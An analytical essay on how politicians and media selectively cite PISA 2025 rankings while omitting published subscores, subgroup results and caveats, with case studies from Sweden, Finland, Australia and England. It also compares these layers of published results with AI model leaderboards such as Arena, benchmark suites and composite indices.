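# Headline rankings and unread findings: what the selective use of PISA suggests about AI leaderboards

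## What PISA and AI leaderboards measure and publish

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) is a test of 15-year-olds, best known for its country rankings. The same publications also contain partial scores, results for groups of pupils and warnings about the data, which people who quote the rankings often leave out. When does leaving them out change the conclusion, and are leaderboards that rank artificial intelligence (AI) models by score likely to be read as selectively?

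### How PISA works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has run PISA since 2000, normally every three years. It contracts out much of the technical work. For the 2025 cycle, it hired a consortium led by the Australian Council for Educational Research, which coordinated test development and analysis, while the company Westat handled sampling and weighting.

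That cycle was the ninth and the largest so far. By the OECD's count, more than 760,000 pupils in 91 education systems sat the test, representing about 33 million 15-year-olds. "System" is more accurate than "country" because some entrants are only parts of countries. China, for example, took part only through Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. The results came out on 8 September 2026 (Chronicle.lu, 2026).

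PISA tests pupils in science, reading and mathematics. Each cycle has one main subject, which gets the largest share of the testing. It was science in 2025, mathematics in 2022 and reading in 2018. The OECD defines all three by what pupils can do with their knowledge. Mathematics, for instance, means reasoning and solving problems in real-world contexts rather than mastering a syllabus. The 2025 cycle also introduced a test of computational problem solving, called Learning in the Digital World.

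PISA tests pupils of a set age rather than a set school year. Under the OECD's rules, pupils are eligible if they are between 15 years 3 months and 16 years 2 months old when testing begins, give or take a month, and have reached Grade 7. Pupils in the same national sample can therefore be a grade or more apart.

Testing every eligible pupil would be impractical, so each education system samples schools first and then pupils within them. According to the technical annex to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, a school's chance of selection is proportional to its number of eligible pupils, and each selected school's pupils are then chosen at random, usually 40 of them.

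The design gives every eligible pupil in a country the same chance of selection, although bigger schools are more likely to be sampled. Suppose a country has N eligible pupils and selects k schools. A school with n eligible pupils has a chance of kn/N of entering the sample, and each of its eligible pupils then has a chance of 40/n of being among the 40 selected. The product of the two is 40k/N, which does not depend on the size of the school.

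In practice the chances are only roughly equal. A school with fewer than 40 eligible pupils enters all of them, some schools decline, and some pupils do not turn up. Statisticians correct for this with weights. A pupil's weight is roughly the number of 15-year-olds the pupil represents, and the national average is the sum of each pupil's score times their weight, divided by the sum of the weights. According to the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment's *PISA 2025* (2026), the national report for England, England began with a sample of 200 schools, each with two similar schools in reserve, and ended with 5,619 pupils from 183 schools.

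The test lasts about two hours, and most systems give it on a computer, though six, including Cambodia and Rwanda, used paper. The computer version is adaptive, which means the software chooses later blocks of questions based on how a pupil did on earlier ones, giving stronger pupils harder questions. This lets the OECD cover a wide range of skills in a short sitting, but because pupils answer different questions, their numbers of right answers are not comparable. A statistical model therefore estimates proficiency on a common scale from both the answers and the difficulty of the questions.

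The Scottish Government explains that the model produces a set of "plausible values" for each pupil instead of a single mark. These are several estimates of proficiency, all compatible with the pupil's answers. Analysts use the whole set to work out averages for populations, and the spread of the values shows how much uncertainty the short test leaves. PISA can therefore describe groups, such as all pupils in Scotland or all girls in Scotland, but not individual pupils.

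The resulting scale has no pass mark. In science in 2025, average scores ranged from 317 points in Rwanda to 597 in the four Chinese jurisdictions, and the OECD average was 482. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the main results chapter, equates about 20 points with a year of schooling at around age 15, but warns against applying the figure mechanically to gaps between countries. The OECD also divides the scale into proficiency levels. It thinks every pupil should reach at least Level 2 by the end of secondary school, and it calls pupils at Levels 5 and 6 "top performers".

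Every average comes from a sample, so a different draw of schools and pupils would have given a slightly different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary across such draws. For a simple random sample, it equals the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average) divided by the square root of the number of pupils. With a standard deviation of 100 points and 5,600 pupils, that is about 1.3 points. PISA's standard errors are larger than this formula gives because pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, so the fortieth pupil from one school adds less information than the first pupil from a new one. On average across OECD countries, 31% of the variation in science scores is between schools.

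Comparisons over time add another uncertainty, called the linking error, because the questions and sometimes the framework behind them change between cycles.

### From the ranking to the technical report

The headline ranking is the single position or overall score that people usually quote from a published assessment. The OECD's summary booklet, *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), gives nearly every system a "Science ranking" and, where possible, a "Ranking change since 2022". The United Kingdom, for example, is eighth, up seven places. The booklet's introduction cautions that PISA is "not simply about rankings".

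The main results volume, published the same day, gives the averages behind the rankings. Its science table lists the education systems in rank order and, beside each one, the others whose averages are not statistically significantly different from its own, meaning that sampling and measurement error could readily explain the difference. The United Kingdom's list contains Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United States.

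A subscore, the next level of detail below the averages, is the result for one part of a test, such as a subject, a skill or a type of task. Reading is a subscore of PISA as a whole, and science has its own subscores. The OECD's *Annex B1. Results for countries and economies*, which belongs to the same volume, has separate tables for explaining phenomena scientifically, evaluating the design of scientific enquiries, and evaluating scientific information to make decisions. It has no such tables for reading or mathematics, the minor subjects of the cycle. National reports can come out later than the OECD's tables. The Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment, for example, left its analysis of England's science subscores to a second volume, due in December 2026.

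A subgroup analysis gives separate results for parts of the population. The annex does this by family background, gender and immigrant background. The OECD included one of these results in its press release. Across its member countries, advantaged pupils scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged ones, which is more than four years of schooling by the OECD's rule of thumb.

Results also come with caveats, which are published conditions or limits on what the results can be taken to show. The shortest in PISA is an asterisk, which the OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* attaches to six countries whose samples did not meet one or more standards. The Reader's Guide in the main volume explains such marks.

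The Technical Report is the fullest account of how the OECD collected, checked and scaled the data, but the OECD had not published it by 8 September. The OECD's notes on data quality referred readers to the report for further details and listed it as "forthcoming". *Fifteen-year-old students in Costa Rica and the context in which they learn*, one of the OECD's short notes on individual countries, also referred readers to the report's Chapter 18, which covers how the OECD judges whether data are fit to publish. The September 2026 volume is the first of three, and the OECD has scheduled the results of an optional foreign-language test for April 2027 and the full analysis of Learning in the Digital World for May.

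### Three kinds of AI leaderboard

A leaderboard is a published table that ranks AI models by score. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), an interview study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, distinguishes those based on fixed test sets from those based on people's votes. A third kind, the composite index, combines scores from several tests into one number.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so the score can be as simple as the share completed, without the statistical methods that PISA's adaptive test requires. A current example is Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has models do work through a computer's command line. *AI Model Evaluations*, from the company Artificial Analysis, lists it among other tests, with results for each.

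An arena's tasks come from its users instead of a fixed set. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, anyone can type in a request. Two models answer anonymously, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) explains that the operators do not simply count wins because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is.

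The scoring therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired contests. It assigns each model a strength, and if two models have strengths a and b, the chance that the first beats the second is a/(a + b). A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never paired, provided they have had opponents in common.

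Arena's published table includes the uncertainty in the rankings as well as the order. In one snapshot, a Google model was first with a score of 1526, plus or minus 10, and a "rank spread" of 1 to 3, which is the range of positions it could hold given the uncertainty of the scores. The model in fourth place had a rank spread of 3 to 10.

A composite index combines the results of several tests into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a widely quoted one, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 uses nine tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The research organisation Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its data include lower and upper confidence bounds for each model's score.

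There are also safety rankings, which order AI models or the companies behind them by measures of safety.

### The layers under an AI score

Most of PISA's layers have a counterpart on the AI side, though seldom all in one place or from one publisher.

| Layer | PISA 2025 | AI leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| Headline ranking | Position in science | Position or overall score |
| Scores and their uncertainty | Tables of averages, with lists of systems that do not differ significantly | Arena's margins and rank spreads; Epoch AI's confidence bounds |
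| Subscores | Subjects; three science skills | Category scores; results for each benchmark |
| Subgroup results | Family background, gender, immigrant background | Rankings for one language or one type of request |
| Guide for readers | Reader's Guide | Methodology pages and change logs |
| Technical account | Technical Report | The developer's system card |

The Intelligence Index shows how subscores relate to a total. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of AI models lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 and subscores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. The plain average of the four subscores is 26.05. Small mismatches like this come partly from rounding and partly from one component that Artificial Analysis freezes when it computes the official total.

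Subgroups on an AI leaderboard are groups of uses rather than groups of pupils. *Text Arena* (2025), from LMArena (now Arena), offered a ranking based only on French-language votes. As of 21 December 2025, it covered 178 models and 52,096 votes. The top model had 179 votes and a margin of plus or minus 47 points.

That margin corresponds to PISA's sampling error, but the sample consists of votes instead of pupils. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, as PISA's sampling error does with the number of pupils. In the later Arena snapshot, a model with 4,273 votes had a margin of 10 points, and one with 84,375 votes had a margin of 3. On a fixed benchmark, the sample consists of tasks, and also of attempts if the tester runs each task more than once, since the same model can succeed on one try and fail on the next.

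Artificial Analysis states on its methodology page that its index is mainly text-based and in English, and that it tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. Arena records new models and changes of method in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The entry for 26 October 2026 announces that votes on images made in Arena's "Agent Mode" now count towards the image ranking. The log also has entries for three of the four days before that, so an Arena position needs a date, unlike a PISA position, which stands until the next cycle some years later.

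Unlike the other documents, the system card comes from the company that made the model, not from whoever runs the leaderboard. The developer describes its own tests of the model, often including tests for dangerous abilities, as well as weaknesses it has found and safeguards it has added. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, so the detailed document can be available before independent testers have produced a ranking. PISA's ranking, by contrast, came out before its Technical Report.

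## Selective use of a true result

Australia's average score in PISA mathematics was 2 points above the OECD average in 2018 and 15 points above it in 2025. A minister could quote both figures accurately and wrongly conclude that Australian pupils had improved. Their average fell from 491 in 2018, according to *Australia* (Thomson, 2020), to 478 in 2025, according to Teacher magazine, which the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) publishes. The lead grew only because the OECD average fell twice as far, from 489 to 463.

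Selective use means citing a true result in support of an argument while omitting a finding that would lead someone who accepted the argument to drop it or hold it less firmly. The omitted finding must have been published with the cited result, in the same assessment's tables, notes or volumes, and early enough for the speaker to have known about it.

### When an omission counts

The requirement that the missing finding was published alongside the cited one excludes a lot of relevant evidence. *Are Australian students' academic skills declining?* (Larsen, 2024) compared 25 years of national and international tests and found little support for a broad decline outside PISA. A politician who quotes Australia's falling PISA scores and ignores the other tests may well mislead people, but the fault is a narrow choice of sources, because the missing evidence is not PISA's. Some limit is needed because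 no speech can cover everything published on a subject, and the documents of one assessment are a limited set that a minister's staff can be expected to have. The requirement also excludes documents that do not yet exist, such as the PISA 2025 Technical Report in September 2026.

Whether an omission matters depends on the conclusion as much as on the figure. When the 2025 results came out, the education researcher Pasi Sahlberg complained to SBS News, an Australian broadcaster, that the media were reporting "all-time-low results" without mentioning the fall across the OECD. The omission is harmless if the conclusion is that Australian 15-year-olds read less well than their predecessors in 2000, because Australia's reading score fell by 37 points over that period whatever happened elsewhere. But the fall across the OECD removes much of the support for a conclusion that Australian teachers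 or the Australian curriculum are to blame.

The same goes for AI leaderboards. A company can say that its model is first on Arena and leave out a rank spread of 1 to 3 without misleading anyone about the published order. The rank spread starts to matter when the company adds that no other model is as good.

### Borderline cases

"All-time-low results" is also a borderline case between selective use and plain falsehood. Australia's 2025 scores in reading and mathematics were its lowest so far, but its science score had recovered slightly, from 503 to 509. A headline about reading and mathematics would have been true, but "results" includes science, so the claim is incorrect even though it is based on real scores. Sahlberg replied that "every country in the OECD" was at an all-time low "in everything", which Australia's science score also contradicts.

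Misreading is harder to separate from selective use. Jason Clare, Australia's education minister, responded to the 2025 results by saying that they showed scores declining the more children were online, and called for a "digital detox" in schools. The data do show that association, but it supports the policy only if screen time is a cause of the low scores, and ACER's research director, Jonas Bertling, told the news site EducationHQ that PISA cannot determine cause and effect. A minister could use the same words whether he had misread the association as a cause or had knowingly left out the warning to use the data selectively. The definition therefore takes no account of motive. A use is selective if the publisher printed the warning with the result and the argument works only without it.

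Training to the test differs in that it alters the score itself, but the two can occur together. Sjøberg and Jenkins, in *PISA*, point to an awkward finding from the 2015 cycle: of all the inquiry-based activities the OECD asked pupils about, experiments and laboratory work had the strongest negative relationship with science scores. Sjøberg fears that countries chasing higher scores will neglect such teaching. Imagine one that cuts laboratory classes, rises in the ranking and announces that its science education has improved. The score would be genuine, and the cut would be a form of training to the test. The announcement would be selective as well, because the same OECD volume reports that pupils with more inquiry-based teaching are more likely to expect a career in science. (All of these are correlations, so the cut might not raise scores at all.)

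Teacher magazine's *PISA 2022* reported in its opening lines that Australia was in the top ten in 2022, mainly because other countries had fallen. Even without that explanation, "Australia is in the top ten" is a fair summary for someone asking how the country compares with others. The same sentence is selective in a speech that credits the government's reforms for the ranking.

Tone is a separate matter from selective use, because two people can describe the same result cheerfully or gloomily without either of them hiding part of it. Therese Hopfenbeck, an assessment researcher quoted in the University of Melbourne's *Beyond the rankings*, suggests that Australians start with what their schools do well before looking for something to fix, and asks whether the glass is half full or half empty.

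### PISA in Swedish newspapers and in parliament

Sweden provides the most detailed evidence on how politicians and journalists use PISA. Swedish students' results fell from average or better in 2000 to below average in 2012. The 2012 scores, published in December 2013, caused a media uproar a few months before a general election. Christian Lundahl and Margareta Serder, two Swedish education researchers, studied how newspapers and members of parliament had used PISA since its launch, and how often they turned to educational research instead.

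To study newspaper coverage, Lundahl and Serder searched a press archive for articles from 2000 to 2016 that contained "PISA", the Swedish word for research and a word beginning with "school". They included the last term to exclude travel writing about the Italian city. The search found 8,619 articles, of which 695 were from the eight main newspapers. They then removed those that mentioned PISA only in passing, which left 380. Of these, 226 used PISA to argue about education and 154 described or analysed the test itself.

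They classified each article by its main argument and noted who was speaking. They also recorded whether it treated PISA and educational research positively, negatively or neutrally, counting only clear cases as positive or negative. In the parliamentary records, they looked for passages where a speaker cited PISA or research for or against a reform.

The number of parliamentary records is less clear. The study's abstract gives 200, from debates between 2000 and 2016. According to the methods section, "PISA" occurred in 176 debates between 2001 and 2017, but only 151 of these were about the OECD's test. "Educational research" (*pedagogisk forskning*) occurred in 27 records. The abstract's figure looks like a rounded sum of 176 and 27. If so, it includes 25 debates that were not about the test. The true total is at most 178 (151 plus 27), and it is lower if any record contains both terms.

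In those debates, members of parliament mentioned PISA 581 times and educational research 94 times. Lundahl and Serder coded 356 of the PISA mentions as arguments about 34 reforms or measures. The most common was making schools more equal, followed by improving teachers' conditions and training. Speakers often cited only the overall results, with 68 mentions referring to falling results and another 21 to results below the average. Only six or seven mentions included any research alongside PISA.

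The six-to-one ratio depends partly on the search term. Swedish has several names for educational research, and two that the search left out appear in 30 and 23 records. A looser search, for "research" within 50 words of "school", found 100 records. With 151 debates about PISA, the ratio is then about three to two, although the looser search also catches other kinds of research. PISA probably did come up more often than educational research, but how much more often is uncertain.

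The newspaper sample cannot be used to answer that question, because every article in it had to mention both PISA and research. Lundahl and Serder give separate figures for 2017, when 3,119 texts in the Swedish media mentioned PISA and schools, while 43 newspaper texts mentioned educational research and schools. But these figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers the media in general and the second only newspapers.

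Their account of how rival parties read the same results is more telling than the totals. The first PISA results, from the 2000 cycle, showed Swedish pupils scoring at or somewhat above the OECD average. Pupils also reported noisy classrooms and little homework. In February 2002 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the Social Democrats, then in government, focused on the scores, while conservative commentators focused on the poor discipline. Both findings were true and were published together. People who heard only about the scores would have missed a problem that pupils had reported. If they had heard only about the noise, they might well have concluded that it was ruining Swedish pupils' results, which the scores did not bear out.

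When scores began to fall, the parties used the decline against each other. The Social Democrats said it showed that the centre-right government elected in 2006 had failed. The centre-right spoke of a school crisis that its reforms would fix. Lundahl and Serder counted 32 cases in parliament of the left using PISA to discredit the right, and 24 of the right blaming the left. Neither account fits the dates very well. Scores had been falling before 2006, and a Swedish pupil tested in 2009 would have started school in about 2000 and spent about six years there under the Social Democrats. But scores kept falling until 2012, when the centre-right had been in office for six years.

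Lundahl and Serder call all this selective use, but they use the term more broadly than the definition above, to include preferring PISA to other sources and taking from PISA whatever suits a party's programme. They did not check each citation against everything the OECD had published to see whether the omission changed the conclusion, so their counts do not show how many of the 581 mentions were misleading. They also had a stake in the subject. They write that critics had openly discredited them and their colleagues in the same debate, and one of the speeches they quote attacks Lundahl's views on school grades. This is some reason for caution about their broader conclusion that politicians and the media are not interested in educational research, but little reason to doubt the counts, which anyone can repeat from public records.

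### Legitimation and learning

Politicians can learn from an international comparison by studying how a successful country runs its schools and adopting what seems to work there. They can also use it for legitimation, citing the country's success to support a policy their party already wanted. Only 22 of the 581 mentions of PISA in the Swedish parliament, about 4%, referred explicitly to something Sweden could learn from another country. Learning may be more common than this suggests, since politicians sometimes copy foreign policies without saying so.

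Researchers call the transfer of a policy from one country to another "policy borrowing". Legitimation, in which people use another country's results to justify a policy they already wanted, can look much like it. Sweden's debate about school grades is an example. Finland did very well in the early PISA cycles, and its schools gave grades earlier than Sweden's did. Swedish politicians named the Finnish grading system as a cause of that success and argued that Sweden should have early grades too. According to Lundahl and Serder, neither PISA nor educational research had provided evidence for this, and Swedish conservatives had been asking for the change for at least three decades.

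Learning from Finland would have meant asking whether countries with early grades generally do better than similar countries without them, and what else was distinctive about Finnish schools. *The Use of PISA Results in Education Policy-Making in Finland* (Seppänen, Rinne and colleagues) describes a public system run by municipalities, with officially no ability grouping and far fewer private providers than Sweden has. A Swedish opponent of private schools could have cited Finland just as easily, with no better evidence.

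Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, encourages countries to look to one another, and writes in the foreword to the 2025 results that a country that succeeds "becomes a reference point for others". The other countries decide what to take from its example. In September 2026 Clare cited the United Kingdom's rise in rank to show "what is possible" and why the reforms Australia was already introducing mattered.

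Politicians can seek legitimation without leaving out anything important, as Finland's ministers did. Seppänen and colleagues went through nearly 1,800 press releases from the Finnish education ministry, dated 2000 to 2016, and found fewer than 50 that mentioned PISA. Those few mostly supported plans the government already had. In 2004 the ministry noted that Finland had achieved excellent results with only average resources and asked for more money, though the same finding could have been used to argue against an increase. After the 2006 cycle, the education minister, Sari Sarkomaa, cited PISA researchers' complaint that Finland had too few top performers, and in the same statement promised more emphasis on practical and arts subjects, which PISA does not test.

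In 2012, however, the Finnish government justified a programme for educational equality by citing gaps that the average score does not show. Children from poorer families were a year and a half behind better-off children in reading, and the weakest schools were two and a half years behind the strongest. The government was again defending its own plans, but it used findings that people who quote rankings usually leave out. Press releases cannot show what Finnish ministers said in private or whether PISA changed anyone's mind.

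Norway, by contrast, meets all the conditions for selective use, if Sjøberg and Jenkins are right about its motives. They write that it promoted computers in schools to climb the PISA rankings. Yet the OECD's own 2015 report on computers, which drew on PISA data, had found no link between spending on them and better results in reading, mathematics or science. It had also found that pupils did significantly worse where schools used computers more than the OECD average, and Norway's schools used them more than any others in the OECD. The report did allow that limited use might be better than none, but that hardly justifies more computers in Norway's schools.

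### Australia's "top five" target

Few governments have committed to a ranking as publicly as Australia's did. In 2012 the prime minister, Julia Gillard, said that a prime test of the country's schools was to be among the top five in the PISA league tables. The Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, compared the attention PISA attracted to that for the World Cup. The Australian Education Act 2013 then set the aim of placing Australia by 2025 "in the top 5 highest performing countries" in reading, mathematics and science. The clause, as Thomson quotes it, doesn't mention PISA or explain how to combine three subjects into one position. The Act also called for a "highly equitable" system, an aim with no corresponding ranking.

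In *Leaning too far?*, Gorur and Wu (2015) examined the average scores behind that ambition. They broke down Australia's results by region, question content and how much of the test pupils completed, and they interviewed measurement and policy specialists. They concluded that the averages were uninformative and in places misleading, and that a closer reading pointed to quite different policies. They thought neither the rankings nor the target deserved much credence.

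Of the three breakdowns, the one by region has the most obvious bearing on policy. Radhika Gorur set out the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *Governments need to look beyond education rankings and focus on inequities in the system* (2016), using the 2012 results. In mathematics, four of Australia's eight states and territories were significantly above the OECD average, and two, Tasmania and the Northern Territory, were significantly below it. The gap between the highest and the lowest was equivalent to about a year and a half of schooling. Indigenous pupils averaged 417 points and other pupils 507, which Gorur equated with two and a half years. (That works out at 36 points a year. By the OECD's current rule of thumb of 20 points, the gap would be four and a half.)

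Gorur read these figures as a reason to target help at particular places and groups. Australia had instead been pursuing nationwide reforms, including a testing programme, a website with comparative information on every school, and an institute for teaching standards. A country whose schools are all mediocre and one with both excellent and failing schools can have the same average and rank but need different policies.

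A country's average depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that country A scores 520 on statistics and 480 on geometry, and country B scores 490 and 500. If the test gives the two topics equal weight, A leads by 500 to 495. If geometry counts for 70%, B leads by 497 to 492, although the topic scores are the same. A government that saw such results would examine its geometry teaching before it reformed the whole system. Later data suggest that Australia's results vary by topic but show no serious weakness. In 2022 the country was above the OECD average in every area of mathematics and strongest in "uncertainty and data", according to Education Matters' *Maths strengths and struggles identified in new PISA report*.

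Completion matters because a pupil who gives up halfway may know more than the score suggests. A separate study for the US National Bureau of Economic Research estimated the 2015 science ranking if pupils had fully tried. Australia would have moved from 16th to 12th, Sweden from 33rd to 22nd and Portugal from 31st to 16th, according to *Question mark over accuracy and reliability PISA tests*, by the Western Australian teachers' union SSTUWA. If lack of effort is part of the problem, a new curriculum will not do much about it. However, these positions are estimates of a ranking nobody observed, and pupils who give up on PISA may also be giving up in class, in which case the low score does partly reflect their schooling.

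Some of what people said about Australia's decline remains true when the results are broken down by region. Gorur wrote that the evidence did not point to a widespread national crisis. But Morsy, Khavenson and Carnoy, in *How international tests fail to inform policy*, found that scores fell significantly between 2000 and 2015 in every state, social class group and type of school. So a politician who says that Australia's results have declined, without mentioning the states, omits nothing that would change that conclusion. The omission matters if someone infers from the national rank that schools everywhere in Australia are at the same level or need the same remedy.

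A common correction to the headline ranking, which also appears in Thomson's abstract, is that the gap between high and low achievers is widening, but whether this is true depends on the subject. In reading the gap did widen between 2000 and 2018, when the score at the 10th percentile, which marks off the weakest tenth of pupils, fell by 38 points and the score at the 90th fell by 15. In mathematics it narrowed a little between 2003 and 2018, because the stronger pupils' scores fell further (35 points against 27), and in science it barely changed.

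A target for rank need not draw attention away from weaker pupils either. Thomson (2012) argued when the target was new that Australia could reach the top five only by raising the achievement of its lowest performers, many of them among the most disadvantaged in the country. But an average rises by the same amount whichever pupil gains the points, so a government can also pursue a higher rank by concentrating on whoever is easiest to improve. Gorur and Wu's analysis shows that the average conceals differences that matter to policy, but not that targeted programmes would have done better than the national reforms, which nobody was in a position to test.

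The target year was 2025, and Australia missed the target. It ranked 11th in science and reading and 17th in mathematics. Seven education systems did significantly better in all three subjects: Singapore, the four Chinese jurisdictions (counted as one system), Macao, Chinese Taipei, Japan, Korea and Estonia. The Act uses the word "countries", so a generous reading might exclude Macao and the four jurisdictions. That still leaves five systems ahead, without counting any that beat Australia in only one or two subjects.

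Compared with 2012, though, the ranks look almost stable. Australia was equal 10th in reading, equal 8th in science and equal 17th in mathematics that year, according to The Conversation's *Australia's PISA slump is big news but what's the real story?*. Anyone who followed only the mathematics ranking would conclude that nothing had changed in 13 years. Over the same period, the mathematics score fell from 504 to 478, which is more than a year of schooling by the OECD's rule of thumb. Because the target was for a rank, it relied on the figure least likely to reveal this decline.

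The reactions in September 2026 resembled those in Sweden. Bertling called Australia "a very strong performer", then mentioned the long decline in reading and mathematics. Clare talked about screens. Correna Haythorpe, the president of the teachers' union, asked people to look beyond "simplistic rankings", called the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils unacceptably large, and asked for more targeted investment. That gap was 80 points in science, slightly less than the OECD average of 85. Haythorpe can reasonably find 80 points unacceptable whatever the figure elsewhere, but anyone who took the remark to mean that Australia is unusually unequal would need to know the OECD average.

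### Do politicians have a choice?

A politician could fairly object that this is too much to expect. A speech has room for two or three numbers, so anyone who quotes PISA in one has to leave out nearly all of its results.

The objection rules out any charge based on omission alone, which is why the definition requires that the omitted finding would change the conclusion. It excuses little else, because the finding that would correct the impression can often be stated briefly. Finland's press release on the 2012 results took three sentences to report that scores had fallen significantly in mathematics and markedly in reading and science, and that Finnish pupils were still among the best in the OECD. Some conditions take longer to explain, so a minister has a better excuse for leaving out how pupils' effort affects the ranking than for leaving out whether the score rose or fell.

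Politicians also have opponents, who are glad to supply an omitted finding when it helps their side. Readers of the 2002 Svenska Dagbladet article, for example, learned about both the good scores and the noisy classrooms. This check works badly for statistical uncertainty, which is of little use to either side. Lundahl and Serder found only a few parliamentary exchanges about how to interpret PISA, and most speakers took the results as correct whether scores were rising or falling.

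The OECD, which publishes PISA, may also be partly responsible. The Conversation's *Are Australian students really falling behind?* reports that PISA gets far more attention than other international tests, and that some researchers think the OECD branded and marketed it to get that attention. If so, politicians who quote the rank are repeating what the OECD made most prominent.

None of these studies can show what politicians had read. A minister who quotes only the rank may have had a thorough briefing, and one who quotes a subgroup result may have found it in a press release. Lundahl and Serder analysed what people said in print and in parliament, and any count of how officials cite AI rankings has the same limit. A researcher would need the briefing papers, or interviews with the speechwriters, to find out whether the other findings went unread. An experiment could go further by giving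 some officials the ranking alone and others the ranking with its caveats, then comparing their decisions.

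## When a difference in rank is a real difference

A country can move up the PISA ranking because its own score rose, because other countries' scores fell, or because a country ahead of it did not take part, and the new rank alone doesn't show which happened. Singapore's science average was 2 points lower in 2025 than in 2022, which is well within sampling error. Singapore dropped to second place because the four Chinese jurisdictions, which had no 2022 result, ranked above it. Australia also lost a place, although its score rose by 2 points.

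A real gain in score moves a country up more places where many countries have similar scores than where few do. In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Insights and interpretations* (2026), the United Kingdom gained 12 points in science and rose seven places. England alone gained 13 points but rose five places.

### England's three rises

England went up in all three subjects in 2025, as Schools Week (2026) reported in *PISA 2025: Rise across the board, but science gender gap opens*. The last two rows of the table below show the rank England would have had if it had repeated its 2022 score, and its rank without the Chinese jurisdictions. Both are calculated from the scores in England's national report.

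| | Mathematics | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 2022 and 2025 | 492, 492 | 496, 497 | 503, 516 |
| Rank, 2022 and 2025 | 11th, 10th | 13th, joint 9th | 13th, 8th |
| 2025 rank with the 2022 score | 10th | 10th | 12th |
| 2025 rank without the Chinese jurisdictions | 9th | joint 8th | 7th |

England rose in the reading rankings almost entirely because other countries' scores fell. Twelve countries were ahead of England in 2022. By 2025, Hong Kong had lost 20 points, Canada 17, the United States 14 and Australia 7, and all four had fallen behind England. New Zealand had lost 4 points and England had gained 1, which left them level. The Chinese jurisdictions came in above England, so eight were ahead in 2025.

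The decline was very general. The national report's table of reading trends covers 34 countries that averaged more than 440 points, and 27 of them fell significantly. Only Türkiye rose significantly. (The report's text gives the number of falls as 33 out of 41, which does not match its table.)

Mathematics is simpler, because England's score did not change. Ten countries were ahead of England in 2022, and nine were in 2025, including the Chinese newcomer. Two of those ten must therefore have dropped behind England, though it rose only one place.

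Science is the one subject in which England's higher score explains its rise in rank. With its 2022 score, England would have come 12th in 2025. If every other country had instead repeated its 2022 result, England's 516 would have put it eighth, where it actually finished, because the effects of Hong Kong's 25-point fall and the arrival of the Chinese jurisdictions cancelled out. England's 13-point gain is statistically significant, but its 2025 score is not significantly different from its 507 in 2018 or 512 in 2015, so "recovered" describes the change better than "improved".

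A rank also depends on which places the table counts as separate entries. The OECD lists the United Kingdom as one entry, while England's national report lists England in its place. After the 2022 cycle, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ ranked Ireland 11th in mathematics and English reports ranked England 11th, both correctly, because they used different tables.

The national report, by researchers at Oxford and UCL, advises caution about rank order for much the same reasons. It notes that rank order ignores statistical significance, that a country can rise just because fewer countries take part, and that repeating the test would probably change the order of the averages. It favours counting how many countries score significantly higher than England, significantly lower, or with no significant difference.

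### Who celebrated and who didn't

The phrase "rise across the board" in Schools Week's headline is true of the ranks but false of the scores, though the article included both. The next morning's newsletter from the education magazine Tes, *Pisa scores rise in science but flatten elsewhere* (Jordan, 2026), took its headline from the scores.

England's Department for Education largely declined to take credit for the country's rise in rank. It called the performance strong, but told reporters that scores in reading and mathematics had not improved in ten years and that it did not want to climb "solely because other countries are declining". England scored 500 in reading and 493 in mathematics in 2015, and neither 2025 score is significantly different. Tes' *DfE hails 'strong' Pisa results, but makes case for change* (2026) led on the same point. The Spectator Australia complained that the department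 had downplayed the results.

Governments are usually less cautious about interpreting rankings. After the 2022 cycle, England rose to 11th in mathematics even though its score had dropped from 504 to 492. Nick Gibb, a former schools minister, wrote in EdCentral of the "phenomenal success" of the reforms he had helped to design. By 2026 a different government was preparing to change the system, and flat scores supported its case better than rising ranks did.

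The department was also a little selective. It said other countries had continued to improve and held up Estonia as a model. In Schools Week, it quoted Estonia's 2022 scores, including 511 in reading. By 2025 Estonia's reading score had fallen to 499, which is not significantly different from England's 497.

The Confederation of School Trusts' *PISA 2025 test results* took the opposite view and praised "continued and sustained improvement" in state schools over several years. PISA gives that claim little support, though it may be true on other evidence, and England's mathematics score is significantly lower than in 2018.

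Severs (2026), in *A flawed Pis-a evidence*, compared England to a pop singer who changes position in a room without moving. He criticised both the admirers of the earlier reforms, who took the ranks as a vindication, and their opponents, who exaggerated some of the caveats. Bokhove (2026), in *Are England’s Pisa 2025 results really worth celebrating?*, also thought many of the claims went beyond the data. Severs himself slipped once when he wrote that the mathematics score was lower than in 2015, since the difference was only one point.

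Most of the rank's admirers did not give the stronger reason for taking it seriously. When scores fall almost everywhere, the cause is probably something that countries share, such as the pandemic. A country whose score holds steady has then coped better than the others, but its unchanged score alone does not show this. Comparing one country's trend with another's also cancels out the linking error, which shifts every country's trend by the same amount.

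In *Why England's schools are doing so well*, Sam Freedman (2026), who became an adviser to the department in 2010, writes that only Estonia did better than England outside the Far East. This is correct on a plain average of the three subjects: Estonia has 511 points, England 502, and New Zealand and Canada 495 each. Chalkbeat (2026) likewise reported that the United States had gained relative standing over recent decades while other countries declined.

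England's rise in the reading rankings is fair evidence that its pupils held up better than Canada's or Australia's, but not that they read better than English pupils did in 2022. Anyone who cites the rank to claim that is leaving out the score.

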